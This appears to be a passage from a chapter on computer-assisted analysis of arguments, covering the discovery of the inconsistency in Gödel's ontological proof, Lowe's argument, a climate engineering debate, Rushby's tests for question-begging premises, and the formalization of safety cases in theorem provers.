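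An even shorter version relies mainly on the first stage of the ontological proof, which Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel-Paleo mention. This stage shows that every positive property possibly has an instance. Since necessary existence is positive, every world has access to a world where something exists necessarily. That second world has to be a dead end, because ∅ is one of the thing's essences. But no world can be a dead end, since every world has access to another.

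There was also another sign of the contradiction. Gödel's step from "possibly there is a God-like being" to "necessarily there is one" normally needs access to be symmetric, but Benzmüller and Scott report that, with the 1970 definition, the provers proved it using reflexivity alone. Benzmüller explains that a God-like being would exist necessarily, so its world would have access to no world, but under reflexivity every world has access to itself. "Possibly there is a God-like being" is therefore false, and an "if" statement with a false first half is true whatever the second half is. It is worth finding out why a proof needs fewer premises than it should.

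Nitpick found no model of the 1970 axioms, but that alone did not prove them inconsistent. Once Scott's clause was restored, Nitpick immediately found a model with a single world that has access to itself and a single being, who is God-like. The model shows that the repaired axioms are consistent.

### A minor slip or a discovery?

In November 2022 the mathematician Timothy Chow argued on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics that the problem was a "minor, fixable bug". He wrote that both the bug and the fix had been known earlier, and that Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had only noticed how bad the bug would be if nobody repaired it. Benzmüller replied that as far as he knew nobody had been aware of the inconsistency before Leo-II found it, and asked for a reference to any earlier report (Benzmueller 2022, *Odifreddi*).

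The repair was old, since Scott's version has the clause. So do some of Gödel's own earlier notes, according to Benzmüller and Scott. They rely on *The Development of Gödel's Ontological Proof* (Kanckos and Lethen, 2019), which transcribes three further versions of the proof from Gödel's papers. It is unknown whether Gödel left the clause out deliberately in 1970. The philosopher Robert Adams had remarked that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, and that unwelcome conclusions follow. Benzmüller and Scott say that he apparently recognized the problem but did not point out the inconsistency.

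People already knew about the odd definition and had a better one, but the contradiction itself seems to have been new. Chow's "minor" is a fair description of the repair but less so of the fault, because the axioms implied every statement until somebody repaired them. Scott avoided the contradiction without knowing it was there, and someone writing a safety case can't count on having an editor with equally good judgment.

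Later tests bear on whether Leo-II was merely lucky. Benzmüller reran the program's code from August 2013 on three problems that assert the inconsistency, and it solved each within ten seconds. Satallax, another higher-order prover from that year, solved none. Both old programs called a modern version of E, a prover they use as a helper, so the tests don't exactly reproduce how they would have performed in 2013. E can now find the contradiction on its own.

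### A paradox in the theory of abstract objects

The philosopher Edward Zalta has spent decades developing a formal theory of abstract objects, such as numbers and fictional characters. Its central idea is that an object can have a property in two ways. A living detective *exemplifies* being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes, an abstract object, only *encodes* it, meaning that being a detective is part of how we conceive of him. A basic axiom is that for any condition on properties, some abstract object encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

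This axiom leads to a contradiction if the theory also allows every formula to define a property. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let *a* be the abstract object that encodes only K. Since K is the only property *a* encodes, *a* exemplifies K if and only if it does not exemplify K.

- If it does, it encodes some property that it does not exemplify. The only property it encodes is K, so it does not exemplify K.
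- If it does not, then it encodes a property, K, that it does not exemplify. This is exactly what K requires, so it does exemplify K.

Zalta knew about this paradox and had blocked it with a grammatical rule that an expression defining a property could not contain a formula about encoding. But the rule didn't count formulas inside descriptions (phrases of the form "the x such that …"), so an author could rebuild the paradox by putting a formula about encoding inside a description. *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, by Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, recounts that this gap was discovered when Daniel Kirchner formalized the theory in Isabelle.

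The repair was to drop the ban, so any formula may now appear in an expression that purports to define a property. Some of these expressions do not denote anything, just as "the largest number" doesn't. Zalta's theory already had a *free logic*, a logic that allows for descriptions that fail to denote, and the repair extended it to cover properties. The expression for K is still grammatical, but there is no such property for *a* to encode.

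The Isabelle model also provides a possible criterion for which expressions denote properties. It represents an abstract object as a set of properties and gives each object a proxy, which determines what properties the object exemplifies. There are more sets than proxies, so some distinct abstract objects share a proxy and exemplify exactly the same properties. An expression that would be true of one of these objects but false of another with the same proxy cannot correspond to a property, so it does not denote.

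In Kirchner's case, unlike Gödel's, the fault lay in the theory's rules for forming expressions. Someone who tested only the axioms could have missed it, but encoding the theory meant making those rules explicit too. A safety case could have the same problem if its template or notation permits a definition that refers to itself.

### The greatest conceivable number

A model establishes that premises can be true together, but it may have nothing to do with what they are supposed to be about. Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, gives a good example from the second chapter of Anselm's *Proslogion*. This is Anselm's other ontological argument, which needs no modal logic. One formalization has two main premises:

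1. There is, at least in the understanding, something than which nothing is greater.
2. If something does not exist in reality, then something else is greater than it.

The conclusion is that the thing in premise 1 exists in reality. Rushby showed that the premises are consistent by giving a model in which the being "than which there is no greater" is the number zero.

We can build such a model by letting the "beings" be the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, saying that all of them exist in reality, and reading "greater than" as "less than". No number is less than zero, so premise 1 is true. Premise 2 is true because every number exists, so its "if" condition is never met. The argument then correctly proves that zero exists. Rushby concludes that nobody has to read the argument theologically.

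PVS, the proof assistant Rushby used, can check models like this. The user gives each uninterpreted symbol a meaning, and PVS fills those meanings into the axioms and generates the results as statements to prove. In another of Rushby's models, nothing is greater than anything else, so every number is a being than which there is no greater. Rushby considers this contrary to the intent of the argument and suggests adding a condition, such as that of any two different beings, one is greater than the other. This condition rules out that model, but the model with zero still satisfies it, because of any two different numbers, one is less than the other.

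Benzmüller and Scott were similarly surprised when they tried a second way to repair Gödel's axioms. They kept the definition of essence and changed the definition of "necessarily implies" so that ∅ no longer implies every property. Nitpick confirmed that the result was consistent, but it returned two models. One was the familiar world with a God-like being. In the other, the only individual did not exist and was not God-like, and being different from oneself was a positive property. They could exclude this model by adding Gödel's principle about conjunctions of positive properties, which Scott's version replaces with A3.

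For a safety case, the author should read the model as well as note that one exists. The two premises of the small safety case, for instance, are both true if M is the number 2 and both `Fails` and `Safe` mean "is even". A more worrying model might be one in which nobody ever attacks M. A reviewer can test whether the premises allow attacks by adding the premise that somebody does attack M and running the model finder again. If a prover derives `False` from the expanded set, the original premises ruled out attacks.

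## Finding premises the text leaves unstated

An argument's premises can be consistent but still not enough to prove its conclusion. This usually happens when someone first enters a prose argument into a proof assistant, because writers leave out premises they expect readers to supply. Logicians call such an argument an *enthymeme*. One example is "M failed every test for dangerous capabilities, so it is safe to release." Its missing premise, that any model that fails all those tests is safe to release, is easy to guess. In longer arguments, people have to look for the missing premise by trial and error, and a machine can check whether each guess makes the conclusion follow.

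### Formalize, test, repair

The work goes round in a loop:

| Step | Who decides | By what standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick out premises and conclusions, choose a logic, write the formulas | a person | what the text seems to mean |
| 2. Search for a proof and for a countermodel | the prover and the model finder | whether the conclusion follows |
| 3. Read the countermodel | a person | whether the author would accept that situation as possible |
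| 4. Add or change a premise to exclude it | a person | whether the author would plausibly agree |
| 5. Test again, also for consistency and for conclusions the author would reject | the programs, from a person's list | no contradiction and no unwanted theorem |

Step 3 matters most. If the author would accept the situation as possible, the argument is invalid. If not, the author must believe something unstated that rules the situation out.

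Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics*, argue that the speed of provers makes it practical to search for unstated premises. Checking whether an argument still holds after one premise is changed may take a philosopher several minutes or much longer with pen and paper, but often takes a prover seconds. Even a simple argument can require several hundred such tests.

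### Lowe's eight premises

Their example is an argument for God's existence that the philosopher E. J. Lowe published in 2013. Numbers, Lowe holds, exist necessarily. But abstract things depend on something concrete, such as a mind, so whatever numbers depend on must exist necessarily too. In slightly shortened wording, the premises are:

- **P1.** By definition, God is a necessary concrete being.
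- **P2.** There are necessary abstract beings.
- **P3.** Every abstract being is dependent.
- **P4.** Every dependent being depends for its existence on some independent being.
- **P5.** A contingent being can't explain why a necessary being exists.
- **P6.** The existence of every dependent being needs an explanation.
- **P7.** No dependent being can explain its own existence.
- **P8.** Only the beings on which a dependent being depends can explain its existence.

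A necessary being exists in every possible world, and a contingent being exists in some but not all. Concrete beings exist in time, and perhaps in space, while abstract beings exist in neither.

For the first version, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the modal embedding and actualist quantifiers described earlier. They defined "abstract" as "not concrete" and left "explains" and "depends on" uninterpreted. They also dropped "can" and "needs to", which seemed merely rhetorical, but were prepared to restore them if the proof required it.

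Isabelle proved some of Lowe's intermediate conclusions, for instance that every abstract being depends on a concrete one. The step that only concrete beings can explain necessary abstract ones had a countermodel even in S5, and so did the final conclusion, that a necessary concrete being exists.

In one counterexample to that step, the numbers 1 and 2 depend on each other as well as on something concrete. Each can then explain the other without explaining itself, and P6, P7 and P8 all hold. The concrete thing explains nothing, so it can be a different contingent thing in each world.

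### Six ways to make it valid

Six further rounds of repair each ended in a valid version. Besides P1, which is a definition, they use the following:

| Version | Lowe's premises used | What it adds or changes | Access must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P2–P4 | Abstract beings are necessarily abstract. Concrete beings exist. | symmetric |
| 3 | P2–P5 | "Explains" is the inverse of "depends on". | reflexive |
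| 4 | P2–P4 | If x depends on y, then necessarily x exists only if y does. | anything |
| 5 | P2–P5 | As version 3, with "necessary" as an uninterpreted predicate and "contingent" as its negation. | (no worlds needed) |
| 6 | P2–P5 | As version 3, but "necessary abstract being" becomes "necessarily abstract being", and likewise for "concrete". A being is necessary if it is necessarily abstract or necessarily concrete. | reflexive |
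| 7 | P2–P5 | As version 6, but a being is necessary if, necessarily, it is abstract or concrete. Abstract beings are necessarily abstract. | symmetric |

None of these proofs uses P6, P7 or P8.

Version 2 came from reading countermodels. In the first, some necessary beings were abstract in the actual world and concrete in another. Lowe's examples of such beings are numbers, which presumably couldn't be concrete in any world, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the premise that abstract beings are necessarily abstract. The next countermodel contained concrete things at worlds where those things did not exist. After Fuenmayor and Benzmüller excluded this too, the prover found a proof.

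They also checked that the premises were consistent and did not imply that everything exists necessarily or cause modal collapse. Version 2 passed these checks, but it still implies that every concrete being is God. Suppose a table in our world doesn't exist in some accessible world. Concrete beings exist, so the table isn't concrete there, which means it is abstract, since "abstract" means "not concrete". Abstract beings are necessarily abstract, and our world is accessible from that one by symmetry, so the table is abstract here too. But it is concrete here, so there is no such world. The table therefore exists necessarily, and by P1 it is God. The check for necessary existence missed this because it tested whether *all* beings exist necessarily, and an abstract being may still fail to exist. A check for "every concrete being exists necessarily" would have caught it.

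Versions 3 and 4 add one formula each:

```
Version 3:   y explains x     ↔   x depends on y
Version 4:   x depends on y   →   □(x exists → y exists)
```

Both proofs start with a necessary abstract being x, which depends on some independent being y by P3 and P4. P3 also implies that y isn't abstract, so y is concrete. In version 3, y therefore explains x, so y isn't contingent by P5. Since y exists and the accessibility relation is reflexive, y's existence is possible, and a being that can exist and isn't contingent is necessary. In version 4, x exists at every accessible world, so y does too.

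Version 5 treats "necessary" as a mere label, so the proof works in ordinary logic. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use this to challenge Lowe's description of the argument as modal. But the conclusion no longer means that something exists in every possible world.

Version 7, the last, makes "abstract" and "concrete" separate predicates, so a being can be neither. If we read "neither" as "doesn't exist", a table may be concrete in one possible world and neither in another, which avoids the problem with version 2. The conclusion is now that something is *necessarily concrete*, whereas Lowe argued for a necessary being that is concrete.

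### What counts as a good formalization

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call their method *computational hermeneutics*, after the theory of interpretation. It borrows from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked how someone could come to understand a speaker whose language they didn't know. His answer relies on a *principle of charity*, which says that we should interpret what people say, as far as possible, as something we could agree with. Applied to arguments, this means assuming that the conclusion follows and discarding formalizations on which it doesn't.

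Validity alone is a weak test, since adding the conclusion as a premise achieves it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, also require consistent premises, no circularity and no idle premises. They take two more criteria from the logicians Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda, which concern how a sentence behaves in other arguments:

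- *Reliability*: the formalization must not make intuitively bad arguments valid.
- *Ambitiousness*: the more intuitively good arguments it makes valid, the better.

Version 2 is unreliable, because it lets us infer from "this table is concrete" that the table exists in every possible world. Version 5 is unambitious, because it treats "necessary" as only a label. "Nine is a necessary being, so nine exists in every possible world" is a good argument by Lowe's definition, but it isn't valid in Version 5.

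The loop stops at what philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*, when the formulas fit the interpreter's judgements about them and further changes bring no real improvement. This leaves plenty of room for taste. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think that version 3 may be the closest to Lowe and that version 7 best balances interpretation with criticism. They don't claim that version 7 is the best possible, and they describe it as a result of the path they happened to follow.

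Even the final version's consistency check needs careful reading. Nitpick's model has one being and two worlds, neither of which has access to any world. Every claim that something is necessarily so is therefore vacuously true, and the being counts as both necessarily abstract and necessarily concrete, although at one of the worlds it is neither. A more sensible model does exist, with a number, a concrete being on which the number depends, and a single world that has access to itself.

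### Whose argument is it now?

One objection to charitable interpretation is that it replaces the author's argument with a better one. The objection is strong here because versions 3, 5, 6 and 7 all treat explanation as the inverse of dependence, which Lowe explicitly denied: "Existence-explanation is not simply the inverse of existential dependence." Fuenmayor and Benzmüller quote this sentence and say they wanted to see what effect the stronger assumption would have.

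Symmetry is also awkward because Lowe wanted to avoid the usual complaints about S5, such as its implication that whatever is possibly necessary is true (◇□q → q). This principle is equivalent to KB's p → □◇p, so versions 2 and 7 bring it back.

Version 4 has better support in the text. Its added premise is half of a definition that Lowe gave, and in the passage that denies the inverse relation, Lowe also says that if x depends on y, x cannot exist without y. But Lowe wrote in a footnote that the argument did not formally rely on this definition. Version 4 also makes P5 to P8 unnecessary, and it would be odd for an author to state eight premises and need only half of them.

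Fuenmayor and Benzmüller acknowledge that, from version 6 on, one can argue that they are no longer interpreting Lowe, and they present the changes as a creative way to improve an argument. Improving an argument is a legitimate aim, but it is different from interpreting one. If Lowe made a mistake, a method that assumes his argument is valid will tend to repair the mistake and so hide it. The remedy is to keep the first version and its countermodel on record and to label every later premise as an addition. A reviewer of a safety case has particular reason to insist on this, because making the case is the developer's job.

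Repairing an argument also leaves its stated premises as doubtful as they were. Peter van Inwagen objects to Lowe's argument that abstract things don't depend on God at all, and Boljevic tries to answer this objection in a thesis on the argument. The dispute is about P3, which all seven versions keep.

### A debate about climate engineering

In *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020) later tried the method on a public controversy, whether to intervene in the climate on a large scale to counter global warming. They formalized eight arguments about risk, and the links between them, from a book by Betz and Cacean based on a study for the German research ministry. One argument *supports* another if its conclusion implies one of the other's premises, and *attacks* it if its conclusion contradicts the other's premises.

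Four of the eight entries are claims with no argument. The other four each contain an inference that needed an added premise. One starts from the premise that our institutions may be unable to control risky technologies over long periods. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the premise that if institutions are unable to do this, a catastrophe is possible. Nitpick still found a countermodel, because the two premises imply only that it is possible that a catastrophe is possible. To conclude that a catastrophe is possible, they also had to assume that the accessibility relation between possible worlds is transitive, so one of the missing assumptions was about the logic itself.

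The links fared no better. There are seven, and Nitpick found a countermodel to each until Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added one of these premises:

- If climate engineering could be catastrophic, it is wrong (two links).
- If every act of climate engineering is wrong, deploying climate engineering is wrong (two links).
- Mitigation, meaning action to prevent climate change in the first place, is not wrong (three links).

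The second is close to trivial. The two arguments that need the first get most of their moral force from it, and it is a very strong principle, since a great many things could conceivably end in catastrophe. Somebody who read only the prose might agree that disaster is possible without noticing that the arguments also require this principle.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also revised Betz and Cacean's map of the debate. In the original map, the claim that irreversible interventions are wrong supports the claim that climate engineering is irreversible. In the revised map, the two claims jointly support the conclusion that climate engineering is wrong, a reading they consider more faithful to the wording.

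They remark that real-life debates seem to need even more implicit premises than philosophical arguments do. This impression comes from a few cases, but it is plausible because philosophers write for readers who look for gaps, while people in a public debate rely on shared assumptions. *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019) cites earlier research which found that the amount left unsaid depends on genre and register.

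### Many premises fit one gap

A failed proof establishes that the argument is missing something, but many different premises could complete it. In ordinary logic the weakest is "if all the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion". Infinitely many other sentences imply this one, including the conclusion itself, and adding any of them would also complete the argument.

At least one more natural premise would fill the gap in Lowe's argument, and none of the seven versions uses it. The premise is that explanations of why things exist can't run in circles or go on for ever. If there is a necessary abstract being, then by P3 and P6 something explains it, and by P5 (with reflexive access) that thing is necessary too. If that thing is abstract, something explains it in turn. The chain has to stop, and it can only stop at a necessary being that is concrete. The new premise excludes the two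 numbers that explain each other and extends P7's ban on self-explanation in an obvious way. With it, the argument finally uses P6. Lowe may have had this premise or version 4's in mind, or may not have noticed the gap. Isabelle can check the proofs, but evidence about which of these is true has to come from what Lowe wrote.

In the climate debate, the choice of premise affects who wins. One argument is that climate engineering is wrong as long as its side effects are unpredictable. To make it valid, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the premise that *any* intervention with unpredictable side effects is wrong. Two opposing arguments attack this premise because mitigation, like everything else we do, also has unpredictable side effects, and mitigation isn't wrong. But the original argument was only about climate engineering. It would be just as valid with the narrower premise that *climate engineering*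 with unpredictable side effects is wrong, and neither attack would apply. The weakness of the narrower premise is that it is equivalent to the conclusion once we grant that all climate engineering has unpredictable side effects.

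## Detecting premises that already contain the conclusion

The narrower climate premise would not persuade anyone who doubted the conclusion, because the two are almost the same claim. Logicians call this *begging the question*, which means assuming in a premise what the argument is meant to establish.

It is hard to say when an argument can fairly be accused of begging the question, because the premises of every valid argument together contain its conclusion. Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter, who published several reconstructions of Anselm's ontological argument in modern logic, therefore think it makes no sense to accuse proofs of God's existence of begging the question: "Logic cannot pull a rabbit out of the hat." But they also say that an argument can persuade only if people can accept its premises without already recognizing that the conclusion follows, so the conclusion has to be "hidden"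 in them. Rushby quotes both remarks and builds on the second. After using the number zero to show that the premises of Anselm's non-modal argument are consistent, Rushby used PVS to find out where the conclusion is hidden in them, and how well.

### Three tests

Let C be the conclusion, Q the premise under suspicion and P all the other premises.

| Q begs the question … | if … |
|---|---|
| strictly | P proves that Q and C are equivalent (P ⊢ C ≡ Q) |
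| weakly | P proves this once we add a plausible further premise, P2 |
| indirectly | Q is exactly the formula needed to finish a proof whose other steps are routine |

Rushby applies the tests after accepting P, since otherwise the other premises would have no purpose. The narrow climate premise, for instance, is equivalent to the conclusion only once we accept the other premise. The strict test takes very little work because the original proof already derives C from Q, so the user only has to ask for a proof of Q from C.

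### The strict test: that than which nothing is greater

In the second chapter of the *Proslogion*, Anselm argues that if the thing than which there is no greater did not exist in reality, we could conceive of something greater, namely something just like it that does exist.

In *On the Logic of the Ontological Argument* (1991), Oppenheimer and Zalta read Anselm's phrase "that than which none greater can be conceived" as describing a single being. Rushby's version of their formalization, shown below, uses "unsurpassed" as shorthand for "such that nothing is greater". The variables range over everything "in the understanding", so ∃x does not mean that x is real.

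| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A being is unsurpassed if nothing is greater than it | God(x) ↔ ¬∃y (y > x) |
| ExUnd | There is an unsurpassed being in the understanding | ∃x God(x) |
| Trichotomy | Of any two different beings, one is greater | x > y ∨ y > x ∨ x = y |
| Greater1 | If a being is not real, something is greater than it | ¬re(x) → ∃y (y > x) |
| Conclusion | The unsurpassed being is real | re(the God) |

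PVS accepts the word "the" only after the user has proved that exactly one such being exists. ExUnd implies that at least one exists. Trichotomy rules out a second, because one of the two would be greater than the other.

The proof is short. If the unsurpassed being, g, were not real, then by Greater1 something would be greater than g, which contradicts the definition of g.

The conclusion also implies Greater1, the premise that every being that isn't real has something greater than it. Suppose g is real, and take any being x that isn't. Then x and g are different, so by trichotomy one of them is greater. Nothing is greater than g, so g is greater than x. Greater1 and the conclusion are therefore equivalent given the other premises, so Greater1 strictly begs the question. Paweł Garbacz had already noticed this in 2012.

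Rushby rewrites Greater1 to explain why this matters. "If x is not real, something is greater than x" is equivalent to "if nothing is greater than x, x is real", which by the definition is God(x) → re(x). Few people would be surprised by the resulting argument that there is an unsurpassed being, every unsurpassed being is real, and therefore an unsurpassed being is real.

### The weak test: an empty "greater than"

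Eder and Ramharter think that Anselm meant only *something* than which there is no greater. Their first version therefore drops the definite article and the trichotomy assumption, and its conclusion is that some being is both unsurpassed and real.

Greater1 no longer follows from the conclusion. A counterexample has two beings, one real and one not, with neither greater than the other. Both are unsurpassed and one is real, so the conclusion is true. But nothing is greater than the unreal being, so Greater1 is false.

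This version passes the strict test only because its premises constrain "greater" so little. They are all true in Rushby's model in which nothing is greater than anything else. Restoring trichotomy excludes that model and makes the derivation above work again. The weaker condition that an unsurpassed being is greater than every other being is also enough. Greater1 therefore begs the question weakly.

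Some P2 will always make Q follow from C, because "If C, then Q" does so for any argument. Rushby says that a person has to judge whether P2 is plausible and innocuous. In this case the weaker condition is easy to accept about God, but it isn't quite innocuous, because it implies that there is at most one unsurpassed being. That is part of what Eder and Ramharter had deliberately left open by reading "something" instead of "that".

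### The indirect test: a premise that fits too well

An author could also get a premise past the strict test by exaggerating it, so that it claims more than the argument needs. The broad climate premise, that *any* intervention with unpredictable side effects is wrong, passes because it does not follow from the wrongness of climate engineering. The narrow premise fails, even though it claims less.

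Eder and Ramharter's second version has a stronger premise of this kind, though they had a different reason for it. They were dissatisfied with Greater1 because it explains nothing about being greater except a contrived link to existence. They replaced it with two premises:

```
Ex_re:      ∃x re(x)                           something is real
Greater2:   re(x) ∧ ¬re(y)  →  x > y           whatever is real is greater

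than whatever is not
```

Together these imply Greater1. But Greater2 doesn't follow from the conclusion, even with trichotomy. The philosopher Douglas Walton complained that Greater2 makes a speck of dust greater than Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack of American folklore. Suppose instead that God is greater than Paul Bunyan, who is greater than the speck, and that only God and the speck are real. Then the conclusion and trichotomy are true, but Greater2 is false. Rushby looked for a plausible P2 that would make Greater2 derivable and found none.

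Rushby became suspicious of Greater2 while proving the theorem in PVS. After the user enters ExUnd and Ex_re, there is an unsurpassed being g and a real being r. If g is real, the proof is complete, so suppose it isn't. Since nothing is greater than g, it would be enough to show that r is. Unfolding the definition and simplifying leaves this:

```
re(r)          given
¬re(g)         given
--------------------
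r > g          still to prove
```

PVS has a command that can replace r and g with "any x" and "any y", and the result is exactly Greater2. Rushby thinks the unfinished proof represents well what a reader knows after absorbing the other premises. A premise that supplies exactly what that proof still needs looks reverse-engineered.

But every necessary premise fills a gap, and almost any of them can be made to come last with enough rearrangement. Rushby therefore applies the test only when the other steps are routine. Unfolding definitions and simplifying count as routine, but a clever choice of which object to consider does not. The proof above requires choosing between g and r as the being that makes the conclusion true, but Rushby considers the choice obvious.

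The search for unstated premises described in the last section tends to produce premises that fail this test, because someone who reads a countermodel or a stuck proof and adds what is missing has reverse-engineered the premise. This is not a fault if independent evidence supports the premise. Rushby also allows for this, and would not object to a premise that its author proposed for conceptual reasons.

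### A version closer to Anselm

Unlike these formulas, Eder and Ramharter's third version captures Anselm's idea of comparing a being with *something just like it* that exists. It uses a set of "greater-making" properties that includes existing in reality. One being is greater than another if it has all the other's greater-making properties and at least one more. A new premise, Realization, is that for any set of greater-making properties, some being in the understanding has exactly those properties.

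The proof now follows Anselm. Suppose an unsurpassed being isn't real. A being with the same greater-making properties plus real existence would then be greater, which is impossible because the first being is unsurpassed.

Rushby introduced the second being by name, as "a being with these properties and real existence". PVS then requires a separate proof that such a being exists, and Realization supplies that proof. Rushby therefore concludes that Realization begs the question indirectly. In an ordinary PVS proof, Realization would be one step among several, and its role would be hard to see.

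Richard Campbell, another interpreter of Anselm, rejects Realization as false because some properties are incompatible. A perfectly just being gives exactly the punishment deserved, and a perfectly merciful one may give less, yet Realization implies there is a being that is both. Rushby's simplified version of Campbell's argument assumes only that for any unreal being there is a real one just like it. This premise is more believable, but it fits the gap between the other premises and the conclusion even more closely.

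In material added to the published paper, Rushby is less sure that Realization begs the question. Deriving "every unsurpassed being is real" from it requires picking the right set of properties, and the choice is not obvious. Rushby admits that this could be a reason to say Realization does not beg the question. The same statement follows from Campbell's premise by trivial steps.

### When the definition does no work

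Rushby considers vacuity a more serious defect than begging the question. If we replace Greater1 with its rewritten form, God(x) → re(x), PVS can prove the conclusion even when the user prevents it from unfolding the definition of God. Rushby calls the argument *vacuous* because its proof works whatever "God" means.

Gaunilo, a monk and contemporary of Anselm, objected that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a most perfect island. When the definition is unused, we can substitute "most perfect island" for "God" and the proof is still valid.

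Rushby argues that the original versions inherit the defect, because anyone could construct them from a vacuous one. One could start with "God" and "real" as uninterpreted predicates, assume that something is God, and write down whatever premise yields the conclusion. One could then choose a definition of God, unfold it inside that premise and rearrange the result. Rushby doesn't suggest that the authors worked this way, but thinks we can't attach any belief to the premises once we see that the authors could have done so.

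Oppenheimer and Zalta's version is an exception, at least formally. It can't be reduced to a vacuous form because the PVS proof that there is only one unsurpassed being requires the definition.

The charge of vacuity seems too broad. The small safety case is vacuous in the same sense, since its proof works whatever `Safe` means, but whether its first premise is true depends heavily on that meaning. If a proof never uses a definition, the definition can only matter by making the premises believable, so we have to check whether it does.

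We can apply this question to Gaunilo's island by keeping the ordinary meaning of "greater" and defining a perfect island as an island than which no *island* is greater. Greater1 doesn't prove that such an island is real. If it is imaginary, something must be greater than it, but that could be a mountain or a god. Greater2 does prove that it is real, because if it were imaginary, any real island, such as Malta, would be greater, and the perfect island would not be perfect. People who accept Greater2 can avoid this conclusion only by denying that there is a perfect island even in the understanding. Some of Anselm's defenders do deny this, on the grounds that any island could be improved.

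### Objections to the tests

In *On Anselm’s Ontological Argument in Proslogion II*, Oppenheimer and Zalta (2022) respond to criticisms of their formalization. Rushby quotes and answers two of their objections to the tests.

Critics object that Rushby attributes question-begging to premises, when it is a fault of arguments. Rushby replies that philosophers have always looked for the particular premise at fault. David Lewis concluded that all ontological arguments are invalid or question-begging, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, and he worried that one version of his own third premise was circular. In *The Ontological Argument and Question-Begging* (1976), William Rowe accused Anselm of begging the question, and the later debate was about specific premises in Rowe's reconstruction. Rushby seems right, but the disagreement makes little difference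 to the tests, which always judge a premise in the context of the whole argument.

The other objection is more damaging. Oppenheimer and Zalta say that inferring C ≡ A from A ≡ B and B ≡ C does not beg the question. They regard this argument as equivalent to one that adds A as a premise and concludes C, but Rushby's test flags the second argument as question-begging. Rushby answers that the test is consistent, because it also flags the first. Given A ≡ B, the premise B ≡ C is indeed equivalent to the conclusion C ≡ A.

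That reply keeps the test consistent, but it means the test rejects good reasoning. Suppose one engineer establishes that an alarm sounds exactly when a valve is open, and another establishes that the valve is open exactly when the pressure is high. Together, these premises show that the alarm sounds exactly when the pressure is high, which neither engineer knew, yet both premises fail the strict test. Rushby accepts the criticism that the definitions are "insufficiently discriminating".

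Reasoning by elimination also fails the test. If a fault is in the pump or the valve, and it isn't in the valve, then it is in the pump. The philosopher John Barker held that arguments of this form don't beg the question. Rushby disagrees, because once we know that the valve is fine, "pump or valve" and "pump" are equivalent and we can't believe one independently of the other. But the test doesn't depend on where a belief came from, so the argument fails even if an engineer learned "pump or valve" from a wiring diagram before anyone looked at the valve.

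Even ExUnd fails the strict test in Eder and Ramharter's versions, since the conclusion, "some unsurpassed being is real", trivially implies that there is an unsurpassed being. Rushby calls it unreasonable to accuse ExUnd of begging the question, as this premise supplies the being that the conclusion is about. The tests flag candidates, and people have to decide which of them really beg the question. In his talk slides, *Mechanically Assisted Examination of Begging the Question in Anselm’s Ontological Argument*, Rushby says that indirect begging is "not a smoking gun" but can "suggest a crime scene".

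### What is left to judge

*Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) describes a distinction some argument theorists make between two types of begging the question. In one, a premise is equivalent to the conclusion, and in the other, whether we should accept a premise depends on whether we accept the conclusion. Rushby's tests check for equivalence, or something close to it, as a sign of dependence. The alarm example shows how one can occur without the other.

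Dependence can also occur in an invalid argument. In Walton's example, a bank manager asks Smith for a reference. Smith says that Jones will vouch for him, and when the manager asks whether Jones can be trusted, Smith vouches for Jones. Rushby formalized this with the rule that anyone a trusted person vouches for can be trusted. It doesn't follow that Smith can be trusted, because the premises are also true if neither man can be. A model finder would find this counterexample, so catching the circle requires no special test.

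In a valid argument, every premise implies that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. Rushby considered using this implication as the test for begging the question, but it would flag every premise. The remaining proposal is to flag a premise only if the implication can be derived by unfolding definitions and rearranging "if", "and" and "not". In an earlier reply to Oppenheimer and Zalta, Rushby had treated begging the question as a matter of degree, depending on how thinly the premise seems to disguise the conclusion once we have recognized it.

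Even a slight rewording of the conclusion may matter, because two equivalent sentences can differ in how well they persuade. "Whatever is unsurpassed is real" gives no reason to believe it. Anselm's wording, that an unreal being would be surpassed by one just like it that is real, suggests a reason, and Rushby grants that this could excuse it from begging the question. Readers who find the reason convincing will disagree with those who don't about whether the premise begs the question, even though PVS can prove that the two formulas are equivalent.

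## Writing a safety case in a theorem prover

Ontological arguments have only a few premises, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting them. *Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) describes the arguments in a safety case, by contrast, as "large, but simple". No single step would be hard for a theorem prover to check, but there are enough steps for a human reader to lose track. Rushby suggests imagining that a sound safety case has been changed slightly so that it becomes unsound, and asking how confident we are that a reviewer would notice.

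Researchers who have put safety cases into theorem provers differ in how much of the case they turn into formulas. Rushby wrote the top of a case as axioms in PVS. Isabelle/SACM keeps the claims in English and links them to machine-checked proofs. A group in Toronto uses Lean to check individual steps of the argument.

### A control system in PVS

Rushby's example is a control system whose safety argument Michael Holloway had written out in prose. It has the same three hazards as the GSN diagram shown earlier, and the same kinds of evidence: formal verification for H1 and fault tree analysis for H2 and H3. (A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it.)

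The main axiom is as follows, with logical symbols in place of PVS's keywords:

```
appropriate(claim, system, context)
  ∧  (∀h ∈ allhazards(claim, system, context): handles(system, h))
  →  safe(claim, system, context)
```

In words, if the safety claim is the right one for this system in this context, and the system handles every hazard, then the system is safe. A system handles a hazard if it eliminates or sufficiently mitigates it. The predicates `appropriate`, `handles` and `safe` are uninterpreted, as is the function `allhazards`, which returns a set. The encoding has no □ or ◇, because it expresses what could go wrong through a list of hazards and their probabilities.

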